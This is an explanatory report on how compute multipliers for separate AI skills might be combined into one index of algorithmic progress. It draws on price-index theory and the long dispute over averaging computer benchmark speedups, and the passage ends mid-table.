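# Combining Gains in Many AI Skills into One Index of Algorithmic Progress

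## Compute multipliers, skills and the idea of an index

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the yearly fall in the computing needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance, when the fall comes from better methods or data rather than faster chips. Researchers usually report it as a single number, the factor by which the required computing falls each year. But an AI system has many skills, meaning kinds of task that researchers can test separately, such as writing code or recalling facts, and a better training method seldom improves them all equally. A single number is therefore an average of unequal gains, and a person or procedure has to decide how much each skill counts. Economists have worked on the same problem for more than a century, because prices don't all rise at the same rate, and they call the combined number an index.

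### Training compute and the curve that shifts left

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while they train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or multiplication. For language models there is a handy rule of thumb, which *LeRoPE* (2026), a paper on how such models keep track of word order, uses for its own accounting:

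C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word pieces, that the model processes in training. *LeRoPE* excludes parameters that only encode the vocabulary from N. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the total comes to 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Performance is usually measured with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a fixed rule for marking them. Another common measure is pretraining loss, a language model's average error per token when predicting the next token of text. A lower loss means better performance.

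Now take one training method and train a series of models with it, each on ten times the compute of the one before. Plot their scores against compute, with every step along the horizontal axis standing for a tenfold increase. The points trace a rising curve. Do the same with a better method and the new curve reaches each height sooner, so it lies to the left of the old one. Because steps on that axis are multiplications, the sideways gap between the two curves is a ratio:

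compute multiplier = (compute the old method needs for a score) ÷ (compute the new method needs for the same score)

Nobody has a model at every point on the curve, so *LeRoPE* interpolates between the losses of the baseline models it has to find the compute at which the baseline would reach the new variant's loss. A multiplier of 1.2 means that the baseline would need 20% more compute to match the variant.

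A multiplier means little without a stated skill and level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the compute needed for a given image-recognition accuracy took 7.7 months to halve at 60% accuracy, but only 0.67 months at 88%. The direction of the comparison can also matter. Anson Ho's essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* compares the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance with the compute that 2024 methods save when they only have to match 2020 performance. The two agree if the old and new curves of performance against compute are parallel, but not if the new curve is steeper. In this report, "compute multiplier" means the extra compute that the old method needs to match the new one.

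Effective compute is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the compute multiplier. It is the amount of compute the old method would have needed for the same result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, still explained the idea this way in a February 2026 newsletter by Ho, using a curve that slides left. (Ho prefers the term "software progress" because much of the gain may come from better data and rather little from algorithms.) A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with a multiplier of 10 has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the same method has a multiplier of only 2 in another skill, the same run has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that skill.

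### Where the measure came from

Hernandez and Brown (2020) introduced an early form of this measure to deep learning in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They calculated how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that drew wide interest to neural networks. By 2019, a newer design could reach that accuracy with 44 times less compute.

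They then combined this with the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018. By 2018 the gain on the AlexNet test was 25-fold, so they estimated that effective compute had risen 7.5-million-fold (300,000 × 25). They interpreted this figure as how much more compute researchers would have needed to reach the capabilities of 2018 by scaling up the models of 2012, with more parameters, more data and a little tuning. They described the estimate as more speculative than the rest of the paper.

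The 300,000 figure was for the biggest experiments of the day, which included game-playing and language systems, but the 25 came from one image-recognition test. Hernandez and Brown also found a 61-fold gain in machine translation in three years, and an 8-fold gain in the board game Go in about one. Using 61 instead of 25 would raise the combined figure from 7.5 million to about 18 million. They thought 25 was probably too low for the systems they cared about, but conceded that they couldn't tell how representative it was of average progress across AI, which is what an index is meant to measure.

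Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, took the measure to individual techniques, benchmark by benchmark. Their subject was post-training enhancements, the things developers do to a model after its main training run, such as teaching it to use a calculator. They called their measure the compute-equivalent gain, and it takes four steps:

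1. Record the performance of a model that has had training compute C and no enhancement.
2. Record the performance of a model with the same compute and the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which a model without the enhancement would reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

This gain is a compute multiplier under another name. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results instead of running their own experiments, so many of their figures are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer is a small language model with access to a search engine, a calculator, a translation system and a few other tools. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, it beat GPT-3, which used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was above 20. On question answering, the gain was above 7. On translation, there was no significant gain (a multiplier of about 1),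 even though the model could use the translation system.

The spread can be far wider than that, even between two mathematics benchmarks. Minerva was a language model with extra training on carefully cleaned scientific papers. The extra training was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1,700 on MATH, a set of hard competition problems, and by about 5 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The 1,700 figure is suspect because it assumes that scores rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, and Davidson and colleagues called some of the estimates they got this way implausibly high. A direct comparison of a small Minerva model with a much larger ordinary one still gave a factor of more than 67 on MATH and less than 9 on GSM8K.

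They also pointed out that a multiplier can mislead even when it is measured accurately. If extra compute barely raises the old method's score on some test, the old method would need vastly more compute to match even a modest improvement, so the multiplier is very large. And a multiplier of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because more training compute tends to help with nearly everything, while many of these techniques help in only one domain.

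The systems and multipliers in both papers are long out of date, but the definition is still in use, and the problem of what to do with a long list of differing multipliers remains.

### Index, basket and weight

Households buy goods and services that can't be added together directly, such as bread and housing. A statistical office therefore lists them, tracks the price of each, and combines the price changes into one number by a stated rule. The number is called an index, the list is its basket, and an item's influence on the result is its weight. For consumer prices, the weight is usually the item's share of household spending.

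Suppose rents rise by 2% in a year and food prices by 10%. For a household that spends 80% of its budget on rent and 20% on food, the cost of living rises by 3.6%. For a household with the shares reversed, it rises by 8.4%. The two households face the same prices, but they need different indexes because they divide their spending differently.

The vocabulary of price indexes also applies to AI. The compute that a method needs to reach a fixed level of skill acts as the price, so a multiplier of 10 means that the price has fallen to a tenth. The basket is the set of skills or benchmarks that the index covers. The weights are harder to choose, because a consumer price index can draw on records of household spending and there is no settled equivalent for weighting coding against recall. The weights would make no difference if every skill had the same multiplier, but Toolformer and Minerva suggest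 that multipliers can differ widely between skills.

### Two skills, two years

In an invented example that illustrates the difficulty, an AI system has two skills, coding and factual recall. A new training method arrives in year 1, and another replaces it in year 2. For simplicity, each multiplier is the same at every level of performance, so successive gains multiply.

| Skill | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
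|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10× | 2× | 20× |
| Recall | 2× | 10× | 20× |

Both skills gained a factor of 20 over the two years, so the index for the whole period is clearly 20. The figure for year 1 should be somewhere between 2 and 10, but we can't tell exactly where from the table alone.

The answer matters because people use single figures of this kind, most obviously in forecasting. Epoch AI notes that if progress is fast, the leading laboratories can reach a given capability with much less compute and perhaps much sooner, and other developers can follow soon after. If a forecaster believes that some capability needs 100 times today's effective compute, and physical compute does not grow, the forecast is two years at the coding rate of year 1 and more than six years at the recall rate.

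Another use is to compare research with hardware. Hernandez and Brown compared their factor of 44 with the factor of 11 that Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would have given over the same seven years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, also found that methods for training language models had improved faster than Moore's law. But Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculated that for small training runs, of around 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have contributed less than better hardware. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares better methods with scale, and reports that the training compute of the top-scoring models grew nearly 5,000-fold, far more than its estimates of the gains from better methods. In the invented case, if chips became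 three times cheaper in year 1, research would contribute more than hardware to progress in coding but less to progress in recall.

Whether progress seems to have sped up or slowed down also depends on which skill is tracked. Hernandez and Brown suggested that gains of only 2× every five years would be a widely understandable sign of a slowdown. In the table, gains in coding shrink from 10× to 2×, while gains in recall grow sharply.

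Finally, economists use price indices to deflate sums of money, which means converting them into real quantities. Suppose a laboratory doubles its training budget in year 1 while the price of a FLOP halves, so that it can buy four times the physical compute. Its effective compute then rises 40-fold by the coding multiplier but 8-fold by the recall multiplier. Anyone estimating real investment in AI with an allowance for better methods has to choose a single number.

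### Three numbers that look alike

Discussions of AI progress often slide between three quantities that are easy to confuse.

An average of benchmark scores describes a single model in percentage points and contains no information about compute. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports both an average of this kind and a compute multiplier for diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words in a flexible order. The multiplier is how many times more training compute these models need than ordinary left-to-right models to reach the same loss. Changing only the rule for scoring the trained diffusion models lowered the multiplier from 17.8 to 12.8 and moved the basic diffusion model's average accuracy over eight benchmarks by 0.4 percentage points.

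An average of compute multipliers compares two methods. It takes a separate multiplier for each skill, 10 for coding and 2 for recall in year 1, and combines them by some rule. The rule uses only the multipliers, not the scores used to calculate them.

To compute a multiplier from an average score, one averages each model's scores before comparing the methods. One then draws a curve of average score against compute for each method and measures the horizontal gap between the two curves. The result can differ from that of any rule that uses only the separate multipliers, 10 for coding and 2 for recall. Suppose that with the old method each tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points to the coding score and 10 to the recall score, so the average rises by 20. The new method's multipliers are then worth 30 points in coding and about 3 in recall, which raises the average by 16.5. The old method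 would need about 6.7 times the compute to achieve the same rise. If coding instead gained 10 points per tenfold increase and recall gained 30, the same calculation would give about 3.0.

The new method is the same for both results, 6.7 and 3.0. Its multiplier is 10 in coding and 2 in recall, and the two tests count equally in the average score. The steeper test affects the result more, and its steepness depends partly on which questions its designers happened to include.

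Published work uses more elaborate versions of the same procedure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one capability score per model to results from 38 benchmarks, then estimated gains in algorithmic efficiency from those scores. They acknowledged that a single number can't really capture what a model can do, and chose it for simplicity. Their efficiency figure is a multiplier computed from a combined score, and the statistical fit determines how much each benchmark affects it.

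## When one multiplier can stand for every skill

The two combined-score calculations gave different answers, 6.7 and 3.0, because the new method had different multipliers in coding and recall. If both multipliers had been 10, each calculation would have given 10, whichever test was steeper. So in some cases a single multiplier is correct, and nobody has to choose weights.

### The exact condition

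Let f_s(C) be the performance that the old method reaches in skill s with training compute C, and let g_s(C) be the performance of the new method. Assume that more compute always improves performance, if only slightly. A single number A describes the new method completely if

g_s(C) = f_s(A × C) for every skill s and every amount of compute C

One multiplier, A, can stand for every skill when the new method does everything as well as the old one would with A times the compute. On a plot of performance against log compute, the curve for every skill then moves left by the same distance, whatever its shape. If coding performance climbs steeply with compute and recall barely rises, this shift adds many points to the coding score and few to the recall score.

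If the equation holds, a measurement in any skill at any level gives A, and so does any average of those measurements. The converse is also true. Suppose A is the right answer however a user weights the skills. Then A is right for someone who cares only about coding, so the old method needs A times the compute to match the new one in coding. The same is true of recall and every other skill. If A is also right for training runs of every size, the old method at A × C matches the new method at C in every skill and for every C, which is the equation.

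Under this condition, every model trained with the new method performs the same in every skill as one trained with the old method on A times the compute. No such match exists in year 1 of the invented example, because an old-method model needs 10 times the compute to match the new model in coding but only twice the compute to match it in recall. With 10 times the compute, it would be ahead in recall. Over the two years together, an old-method model with 20 times the compute matches the new model in both skills.

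Economists similarly describe production as a function that turns inputs into output. They call technical change factor-augmenting if it has the same effect as having more of one input, so that a factory with K machines now produces what A × K machines would have produced before. For algorithmic progress, that input is compute. Economists also distinguish neutral from biased change, and the lecture chapter *Skill-biased technical change. Balanced growth theorems* gives three definitions of neutrality, named after Hicks, Harrod and Solow. Those definitions concern the balance between inputs such as capital and labour, whereas an index of algorithmic progress needs neutrality between outputs, meaning the same multiplier in every skill.

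When change is biased, there is more than one natural measure of how much a technology has improved. In year 1, the old method would need 10 times the compute to do at least as well as the new model in both skills. But the new method would need half the compute to do at least as well as the old model in both, because recall limits the saving. Caves, Christensen and Diewert (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Index Numbers*, defined comparisons of this type, called Malmquist comparisons, for technologies with any pattern of bias. For one flexible family of production functions, they showed that a common productivity index, after a correction for scale, equals the mean of two such comparisons. Both comparisons are legitimate, and they agree when one multiplier fits every skill.

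### Gains that grow with scale

The condition can fail because multipliers differ between skills, as Toolformer's did between factual knowledge and translation. Different measures can even improve at different times. Ho notes in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that language models' predictions of text improved fairly steadily, while context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew slowly until around 2022 and then rose sharply.

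A single multiplier can also fail within one skill, if its value changes with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested for this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by comparing two designs for language models. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a transformer, the design that replaced it from about 2017, relates the tokens in a passage to one another directly. The team trained small models of both kinds, with at most 29 million parameters, on the same collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate (roughly, how far each training step adjusts the model) for each design and size, and recorded the lowest loss each design reached at each level of compute.

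To match a transformer trained on about 10¹⁵ FLOP, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute. To match one trained on about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it would need 26 times as much. (A revision of the paper puts the first figure at 7.9.) The reason is that the two curves have different slopes. Gundlach and colleagues fitted each with a power law:

loss − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can eliminate, a is a constant for each design, and α sets how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. They found α to be 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the LSTM's compute gives a multiplier that grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute raises it about 2.4-fold. The multiplier would stay constant only if the two values of α were equal.

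The multipliers came close to equal in another comparison. The team undid four later refinements together in a modern transformer, which gave an α of 0.089. The multiplier between the two versions hardly changed with scale, but it was only about 1.3. The team had got 3.4 by undoing the refinements one at a time and multiplying the separate gains. So the multiplier of a single technique can also depend on which other techniques the model already has.

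The gain from an improvement can also shrink and then grow as scale increases. In 2022 developers got a better rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. According to the formula in the paper, the new rule gave a gain of about 2.6 times for training runs that used 10¹⁶ FLOP under the old rule, almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and about 7 times at 10²³ FLOP.

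### The extrapolation and its critics

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the frontier of compute for 2025 on the trend they used, which gave a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. This includes a factor of 2, taken from other studies, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule made up 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates that the same innovations would have produced only a 155-fold gain if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7.

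Growth in compute can therefore look like continuing algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay that questions estimates of rapid progress, gives a hypothetical example in which transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only build bigger models, a comparison with LSTMs shows an extra tenfold gain by 2025, or roughly 39% a year, even though nobody has improved the algorithm since the switch.

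The choice of reference method therefore matters as much as the choice of scale. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The multiplier grew by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stayed at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thought the results gave considerable support to scale dependence but called the extrapolation behind the big numbers heroic. The experiments ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and to less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so reaching 10²³ means extending the trends by five orders of magnitude. The scale dependence might change over that range. The experiments also left out post-training, and the paper's figure for better data came from other studies. Ho added that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he thought was easier to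 explain by better data.

The paper's sensitivity test supports his caution. The revised estimate of the total gain at the compute of 2023 is 3,360-fold. If the gap between the two values of α is a quarter smaller or larger than measured, with the curve held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the estimate becomes 485 or about 36,000, so a modest error in slope changes it by a factor of about ten in either direction. The growth from 6.3 to 26 is better supported. The figure of 26 implies an LSTM run of about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which extends the LSTM's curve only about one order of magnitude beyond the experiments. Even if the gap between the slopes were a quarter smaller, the multiplier would still grow with scale, which would violate the condition.

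Newer techniques show signs of the same problem. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models keeps rising with compute, though their estimates differ, with one at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. It also cites a paper in which filtering the training data helps small runs but eventually hurts large ones. For the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models, Forethought found only suggestive evidence, and no study that gives the multiplier as a function of compute.

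### Gains in proportion, and gains out of proportion

A multiplier can change with scale without creating a weighting problem. Suppose it is 6 for small runs and 26 for larger ones, but at each scale it is the same for coding and recall. Anyone quoting a figure then has to state the scale, but every set of weights gives the same figure at that scale.

This is an application of the composite commodity theorem, which the economist John Hicks published in 1939. If the prices of a group of goods always rise and fall by the same percentage, we can treat the group as one good. Here the compute needed for a skill takes the place of its price, so the theorem applies if the compute needed for every skill falls by the same percentage between the dates compared. This condition is weaker than requiring the same multiplier at every amount of compute.

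When skills improve at different rates, one multiplier can still show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, as long as the ratio between those rates stays fixed. If coding efficiency always doubles three times for every doubling in recall, the weights affect the average number of doublings per year but not whether that number is rising or falling. In the invented example, coding improves first and recall catches up later, so the weights can also affect the trend.

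When gains are out of proportion, somebody has to decide what a mixture of skills is worth. Let V be a function that takes a model's performance in each skill and returns one number, which goes up when any skill improves. For a given V and a given amount of compute, the overall multiplier is the number M that solves

V(old method at M × C) = V(new method at C)

In year 1, M must lie between 2 and 10. With twice the compute, the old method matches the new one in recall but is still behind in coding, so its value is lower. With ten times the compute, it matches the new method in coding and is ahead in recall, so its value is higher. If performance and V change smoothly, the two values are equal somewhere in between, at a point that depends on V. A software company would rightly put M near 10, and a publisher of quiz books would rightly put it near 2.

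M also depends on C, even if the separate multipliers stay at 10 and 2. Let V be the plain average of two test scores. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points in recall and 10 in coding among small models, and 10 in recall and 30 in coding among large ones. M is then 3.0 for small runs and 6.7 for large ones, even though V and the new method are the same for both.

### Separability and homotheticity

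Economists have two conditions on V that make an index less dependent on circumstances.

Separability concerns things outside the basket. Coding and recall are separable from everything else if the amount of coding skill that a user would give up for a little more recall doesn't depend on anything but coding and recall. We can then write V as

V = W(h(coding, recall), everything else)

Here h is an inner score for the two skills, and W combines it with the rest. As long as the rest stays the same, M depends only on h, and the particular value of the rest doesn't matter. Without separability, M can change because of something unrelated to the two methods. For example, someone with a good search engine has less use for a model's recall than someone without one. Anyone reporting an index for this pair of users would need to state whether a search engine is available.

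A household has homothetic preferences if, at given prices, it divides its budget in the same proportions however rich it is. Real households don't have such preferences, since poorer ones usually spend a larger share on food. Under homothetic preferences, the cost-of-living index is the same at every standard of living. *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality* (Samuelson and Swamy, 1974) is the classic survey of such indexes. *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) treats homothetic preferences as a separate case, after the general cost-of-living index for a single household.

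To carry this over to AI, we need a unit of skill that it makes sense to multiply. Effective compute will do, measured separately for each skill. In year 1, an old-method model trained on M × C has M × C in both skills, and a new-method model trained on C has 10 × C in coding and 2 × C in recall. The equation for M becomes

V(M × C, M × C) = V(10 × C, 2 × C)

If V is homothetic in these units, multiplying both sides' skills by the same factor never changes which side is worth more. We can therefore divide every skill by C, which leaves V(M, M) = V(10, 2), so M is the same for runs of every size. M still depends on V, so the software company and the publisher continue to disagree about its value.

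Homotheticity is a strong assumption. Many users have little use for generated code until it runs reliably, and then they care a great deal about it. The weight they put on coding rises as models improve, so for them M changes with scale. Even under homotheticity, M can change with scale if the separate multipliers do, as the LSTM's did.

### Changing the scale of the score

Benchmark points wouldn't have worked as the unit, because they have no fixed meaning. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) describes the typical benchmark as a grab-bag of tasks scored by the fraction completed. If the designers happen to include many tasks of similar difficulty, a small gain in ability near that difficulty produces a big jump in the score. We can use such scores to rank models roughly, but not to judge whether going from 30 to 40 is as much progress as going from 60 to 70.

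A compute multiplier for one skill avoids this problem. It is the m that solves f_s(m × C) = g_s(C), which requires only that two scores be equal. Replacing the score with its square, its logarithm or any other relabelling that keeps the same order leaves equal scores equal, so m doesn't change. Lizka similarly argues that the number of months by which one group of models trails another on a benchmark can be informative even if nobody knows what a point on the benchmark is worth.

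An average of scores, however, can rank models differently when one test is rescaled, even if the new scale keeps every model in the same order on that test. Suppose one model scores 50 in coding and 80 in recall, and another scores 70 and 64. The second has the higher average, 67 against 65. If we square the recall scores and divide by 100, they become 64 and about 41. The first model now has the higher average, 57 against about 55.5, although neither model has changed.

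A multiplier computed from average scores has the same problem. Dividing the coding score by 3 and multiplying the recall score by 3 turns one case into the other, so the multipliers of 6.7 and 3.0 differ only because the scores are scaled differently. Multipliers measured separately in each skill and then combined don't have this problem, and neither does a value function that takes effective compute as its input.

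The multiplier can still depend on the level chosen. Relabelling 60% accuracy doesn't change the multiplier there, but the multiplier at 88% may be quite different. As Ho describes in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu avoided this choice for image recognition by fitting a statistical model that in effect averages over levels. Their method requires an assumption about the shape of the curves and more data than is usually available.

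Lizka doubts that combining many benchmarks removes the distortions. Most benchmarks are not independent, so 20 that show the same trend may amount to about three separate pieces of evidence. The figure of three is a guess, but the point about independence is sound.

### Correlated skills with unequal multipliers

Strong correlation between skills doesn't imply that they have equal multipliers. Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything, and analyses of benchmark data find that a single common factor accounts for much of the variation between models, but the multipliers can still differ enough to matter in practice.

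Suppose we train four models with each of the year-1 methods, using 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute, and scores on both tests rise by 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. The new method's multiplier of 10 then adds 20 points in coding, and its multiplier of 2 adds about 6 points in recall.

| Compute | Old method: coding | Old method: recall | New method: coding | New method: recall |
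|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 16 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 36 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 70 | 90 | 76 |

Coding and recall scores have a correlation of 0.96 across the eight models, even though one skill's multiplier is 10 and the other's is 2. Most of the correlation comes from compute, which varies a thousandfold and raises both scores. If the tests were half as steep and compute spanned a factor of a million in tenfold steps, the correlation would rise to 0.99 and the multipliers would stay the same.

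A better check is to compare old-method and new-method models that have the same score in one skill. In the table, an old-method model that scores 36 in recall would also score 36 in coding, but the new-method model that scores 36 in recall scores 50 in coding. A gap like this barely lowers the correlation, though it is the only evidence that the multipliers differ.

Another check is to look for pairs of models in which each beats the other at some skill. If all methods differed only by a single multiplier, the model with more effective compute would be ahead in every skill, and such pairs would appear only because of noise in the tests. Lizka describes an apparent case from December 2025 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Of two models in Google's Gemini 3 family, one solved about 60% of the problems in the three standard tiers and 5% of those in the hardest tier, while the other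 solved about 40% and 20%.

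## Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of compute multipliers

Few people who report a rate of algorithmic progress have worked out what each skill is worth to them. They usually take the separate multipliers and average them. Even with equal weights, the result depends on the kind of average. For year 1 of the invented example, with multipliers of 10 in coding and 2 in recall, the three common ones are:

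- harmonic mean: 2 ÷ (1/10 + 1/2) = 3.3
- geometric mean: √(10 × 2) = 4.5
- arithmetic mean: (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6

When multipliers differ, the harmonic mean is always the lowest of the three and the arithmetic mean the highest.

### Total compute and average growth

Suppose a laboratory trains one model for coding and another for recall, and with the old method it spends 50 units of compute on each. The new method gives the same performance for 5 units in coding and 25 in recall. The laboratory now needs 30 units instead of 100, a 3.3-fold saving, which is the harmonic mean. In general,

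total saving = 1 ÷ (w₁/m₁ + w₂/m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers, and w₁ and w₂ are the two skills' shares of the old method's compute. A laboratory that used to spend 90 of its 100 units of compute on coding would now need 9 + 5 = 14 units in total, a 7.1-fold saving.

An arithmetic mean gives the same saving if it is weighted by the shares of compute spent on each skill with the new method. The first laboratory now spends a sixth of its compute on coding and five sixths on recall, and 10 × 1/6 + 2 × 5/6 is again 3.3. The figure of 6 applies to a second laboratory that spends 50 units on each skill with the new method. The old method would have needed 500 units for the same coding and 100 for the same recall, six times as much in total. The second laboratory does five times as much coding relative to recall as the first, which accounts for the whole difference between 3.3 and 6.

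Both calculations assume that a developer can divide compute between skills. A general-purpose model learns coding and recall in the same training run, so it has no compute shares to use as weights. For such a model, the harmonic and arithmetic means describe a hypothetical set of specialist models.

The geometric mean averages growth rates. In year 1 the compute needed for coding halves 3.3 times and the compute needed for recall halves once. The average is about 2.2 halvings, which is a factor of 4.5. This isn't the total gain for any particular bundle, but it stays the same when the ratios are inverted. The new method needs 0.1 of the old compute for coding and 0.5 for recall, and the geometric mean of these is 0.22, or 1 ÷ 4.5. Their arithmetic mean is 0.3, or 1 ÷ 3.3, so arithmetic averaging can give a gain of 6 or 3.3 from the same data, depending on which way the ratios are written.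 *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement on computer performance, gives a more extreme example, in which each of two computers appears to be 5.05 times as fast as the other.

### The dispute over computer benchmarks

Computer engineers have argued about these averages since the 1980s. They often report a machine's result on each benchmark as a ratio to a reference machine's result. *How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) recommended the geometric mean for such ratios. *Measurement of Pollution* (Roberts, 2009), a lecture on measurement theory, retells one of that paper's examples, with three systems, R, M and Z, and five benchmarks.

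| Average | Reference | R | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | R | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Arithmetic | M | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Geometric | R | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Geometric | M | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

R has the lowest arithmetic mean of the three when R is the reference and the highest when M is the reference. The order by geometric mean is R, M, Z with either reference.

Fleming and Wallace also proved that the geometric mean is the only average with three properties. If all the inputs are equal, the average is that same number. The order of the inputs doesn't matter. And if two lists are multiplied together item by item, the average of the products is the product of the averages. For two skills the proof takes one line. Call the average F(a, b). Then

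F(a, b)² = F(a, b) × F(b, a) = F(ab, ba) = ab

so F(a, b) must be √(ab).

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, accepted that the geometric mean is consistent but called it "consistently wrong". His premise was that the ultimate measure of a computer is the time it takes to do a given amount of work. He imagined two programs, each with 100 million arithmetic operations, run on three computers.

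| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (seconds) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2 (seconds) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total (seconds) | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean speed | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Speeds are in millions of operations per second. Computer 3 finishes the work in 1/25 of the time Computer 1 takes, yet its arithmetic mean speed is a tenth as high. The geometric mean is the same for Computers 1 and 2, though one takes nine times as long as the other. Only the harmonic mean agrees with the total times, because it equals total operations divided by total time. Smith advised adding up the times before dividing by the reference machine's total.

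Eeckhout took Smith's side again in 2024, recommending the harmonic mean in a paper whose title begins "R.I.P. geomean speedup". Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, replied that the harmonic mean is right only if the absolute reduction in running time matters, as when a user runs all the programs one after another. That usually isn't what matters in a benchmark suite. On one machine, a program in the widely used SPEC suite takes 503 seconds and another takes 113, but this doesn't make the first 4.5 times as important. Nematallah recommends the geometric mean if the same percentage gain should count equally on every benchmark.

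His objection about length doesn't apply to every harmonic mean. An equal-weighted harmonic mean of speedups ignores how long each benchmark runs, and Eeckhout's title proposes an "equal-time" version. But it still assumes a workload in which every program took the same time on the old machine. Where there is a real workload, Nematallah himself uses the harmonic mean, weighting each part by its share of the original running time. He points out that this generalises Amdahl's law, the standard formula for how much faster a program becomes when only part of it speeds up. The same formula gives the laboratory's total saving.

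So the dispute is largely about whether there is a fixed body of work to add up. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) argues that no mean gives a fair overall figure, and that the geometric mean suits successive speedups of one program, not speedups of different programs. That seems too strict for a user who knows the workload, since the total time is then well defined.

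The same argument now arises in AI. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) favours the harmonic mean for language-model leaderboards because it penalises weak results more heavily. In *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested how much 16 AI coding agents could speed up 32 scientific programs, the choice of mean changes which agent comes first. The main score is the average fraction of running time saved, which was 67.4% for the agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 59.4% for the one built on Claude Opus 5.5. These savings correspond to harmonic mean speedups of about 3.1 and 2.5. By the geometric mean, the Opus agent was ahead, with a speedup of 3.94 to the Sonnet agent's 3.83.

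The Sonnet agent made every program at least 1.25 times as fast. The Opus agent missed that mark on five programs, three of them because the provider's safety system stopped the run. Its larger gains on other programs make up for this in the geometric mean but not in the harmonic mean. Each agent had only one attempt per program, so the Opus agent's narrow lead in the geometric mean may be noise.

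### Changing the reference method

Measurement theory has a general test for averages. Roberts calls a statement meaningful if its truth or falsity doesn't change when we switch to another acceptable scale. "Twice as heavy" is meaningful because it holds in both kilograms and pounds, but "five per cent warmer" is not, because it can be true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius. Mass is on a ratio scale, which means we can change the unit but not the zero.

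Suppose that each input to an average has its own ratio scale, and that changing any input's units may change the result only by a constant factor. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce showed in 1964 that a continuous average must then be a constant times a product of powers of the inputs. Aczél and Roberts (1989), in *On the possible merging functions*, found that if the average also treats all inputs alike, and gives x when every input is x, it must be the geometric mean. Under other conditions, it must be the arithmetic mean.

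Compute doesn't quite fit the premise of separate rescaling. Compute for coding and compute for recall are both measured in FLOP, so a change of unit affects both equally, and their sum is meaningful. Separate rescaling occurs when researchers change the reference method. For example, two new methods, P and Q, could be compared with either of two references, A and B, where B has a multiplier of 5 over A in coding and 1 in recall.

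| | P against A | Q against A | P against B | Q against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Recall | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
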